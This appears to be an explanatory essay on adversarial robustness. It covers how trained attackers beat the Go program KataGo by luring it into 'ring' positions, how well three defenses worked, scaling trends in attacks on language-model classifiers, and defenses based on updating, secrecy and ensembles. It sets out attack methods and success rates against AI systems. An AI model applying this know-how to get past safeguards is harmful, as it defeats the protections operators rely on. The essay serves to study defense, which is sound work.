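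The attacker was bad at Go. Wang and colleagues put it on a public server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. A novice on the research team also beat it, even though the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo would easily beat that novice. The attacker was at some disadvantage against people because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have won it many more games. Adam Gleave, who worked on the project, told Scientific American that such attackers were "still pretty weak".

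People can learn the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo program run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving that program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

### A blind spot for rings

The attacker lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a closed ring, then slowly surrounds the ring. A person of ordinary skill can see the danger and has many chances to save the stones, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture.

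*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that such rings rarely occur in human games. They are also rare in KataGo's games against itself, and KataGo's developer explains in a comment under *Beyond the Board* that self-play therefore provides too few examples to learn from. Rings also vary enormously in their size, in the stones inside them and in the groups fighting around them. The developer expects any one attacker to find and exploit one or two of KataGo's mistakes, leaving many others undiscovered.

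KataGo's general skill did not help because its training rarely tested it on this kind of position. A defender trained against the attacks its designers can imagine might stop those attacks very well and still have a similar gap.

### Three attempts at a repair

Go should be an easy place to repair such a weakness. The attacker has few legal moves, everyone knows what the blind spot is, and a teacher can explain to a beginner how to avoid it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

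1. KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions with rings.
2. The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of an arms race, in which an attacker learned to beat it and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker.
3. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can more easily relate distant parts of the board. KataGo's network builds up its picture from small neighboring areas, which some people had blamed for the blind spot.

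The first two defenses worked well against attackers KataGo had already faced. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows the computing power used to train each attacker as a share of that used to train the defender.

| Defender | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
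| KataGo trained on rings (May 2024) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo trained on rings (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row shows 10% rather than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the computing power used to train KataGo. The last percentage is high mainly because the vision transformer had much less training than KataGo. The researchers also adapted an existing attacker to play against it, and the adaptation alone took less computing power than the vision transformer's training. The vision transformer played only about as well as top humans, so it is a weaker test of superhuman skill. Its losses still show that KataGo's type of network was not the only cause of the blind spot.

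Every attacker in the table used some kind of ring. Another attacker, not in the table, exploited a different flaw and won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that examined 512 positions per move. It led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a sequence that relied on taking one back, which a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade. KataGo's developer found that its network did not account for the rule in these positions, probably because the rule almost never matters.

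The defenses made KataGo harder to beat. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Training KataGo to resist the attacks from the nine rounds took one-eighteenth of the computing power needed to find them. The hard part was anticipating new attacks. Tseng and colleagues think a defender might become secure if researchers could discover a much wider range of attacks to train it on, or if it could learn more general lessons from each attack.

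In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined KataGo's type of network with transformer layers. This cut the estimated success rate of the original ring attack from 70% to 24%, based on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had published. That is an improvement, but earlier defenses also did well against the original attacker and failed only when researchers trained a new one.

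### Larger language models

Go programs might be unusual, so it matters whether language models become harder to attack as they grow. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using models with from about 8 million to 14 billion weights. In most of the tests, a model had to sort text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email, while an attacker tried to make it choose wrongly.

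Without special training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On one task, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion weights. On another, a model more than 50 times as large as its predecessor was easier to fool.

Training the models on examples of attacks helped much more. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but they used more computing power in total because each round required more. They also resisted slightly changed attacks better, although no model reliably resisted a very different kind.

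Howe and colleagues then asked what happens when both sides spend more. On a spam-detection task, they measured how much computing power an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. Their results roughly follow

A = c × Dˢ,

where D is the computing power spent on defensive training, A is what the attacker needs, and c and s are constants for a given model. At every size they tested, s was below 1, so an attacker who matched each increase in the defender's spending would gain ground. If s were 0.8, for example, and both sides doubled their spending ten times, the attacker would need 256 times as much as before but would have 1,024 times as much.

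Encouragingly, larger models took more resources to attack when the resources used for defensive training were held equal. If that trend continues, defense could eventually require fewer resources than attack. This extrapolates a long way from models that are small by 2026 standards, but it gives a defender some reason to want a larger model, provided that the defender also puts resources into defensive training.

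Better training can make a model harder to attack without making it larger. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking and a defending language model together, much like the arms race in Go. Three kinds of attack that adapt to their target succeeded 45% to 62% of the time before this training and 7% to 25% afterward. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the strongest protection for AI agents came from restricting what they may do, because an attacker can keep adapting to any fixed detector of malicious text.

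### Defenders that change, hide or work together

KataGo's attackers could practice for as long as they liked against a copy that never changed, but a real defender might deny its attackers that advantage. An AI that guarded the world's computer networks, for example, could learn from each attempted attack. After KataGo's developer added the first ring positions to its training, the original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of its 50 games against one later version. Wang and colleagues needed about half as much computing power again to adapt the attacker, and even then it won only 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. A defender that updates faster than attackers can adapt might therefore stay ahead, as long as it survives the attacks it learns from.

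Keeping the defender's workings secret would also help. The ring attacker had never practiced against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against them. Those rates are much lower than 97%, but at 6.1%, 37 independent attempts would still give an attacker a 90% chance of at least one success. Secrecy gave less protection against a person who understood the strategy, since Pelrine also beat Leela Zero. An attacker might find a weakness in a public AI model and use it against a secret one with similar training.

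A defender could run several different programs on the same game and raise an alarm whenever another program's estimate of who was winning differed sharply from KataGo's. This would be better than choosing one of the three programs at random, which would still let the attacker win about 36% of games, nearly all of them against KataGo. The programs would need different weaknesses, though. All three, and the vision transformer, learned mainly through self-play and had some trouble with rings, so they could fail together like the correlated layers of a network's defenses.

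A player weaker than KataGo can still give it a useful second opinion. Tseng and colleagues found that an amateur can choose the right defensive moves against their attacks virtually every time. But an amateur who overruled KataGo throughout a game would make it play much worse, so someone would have to know when to step in. Now that people know about rings, a short program could search the board for them and call the amateur, but nobody would have known to write that program before 2022.

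Defenders can use the same method as KataGo's attackers. If a government obtained a copy of the AI model criminals were using, it could practice against the copy and might find a weakness that a much less capable system could exploit. Criminals who rely on public models would be especially vulnerable, while a group that had secretly trained its own model would be much safer.
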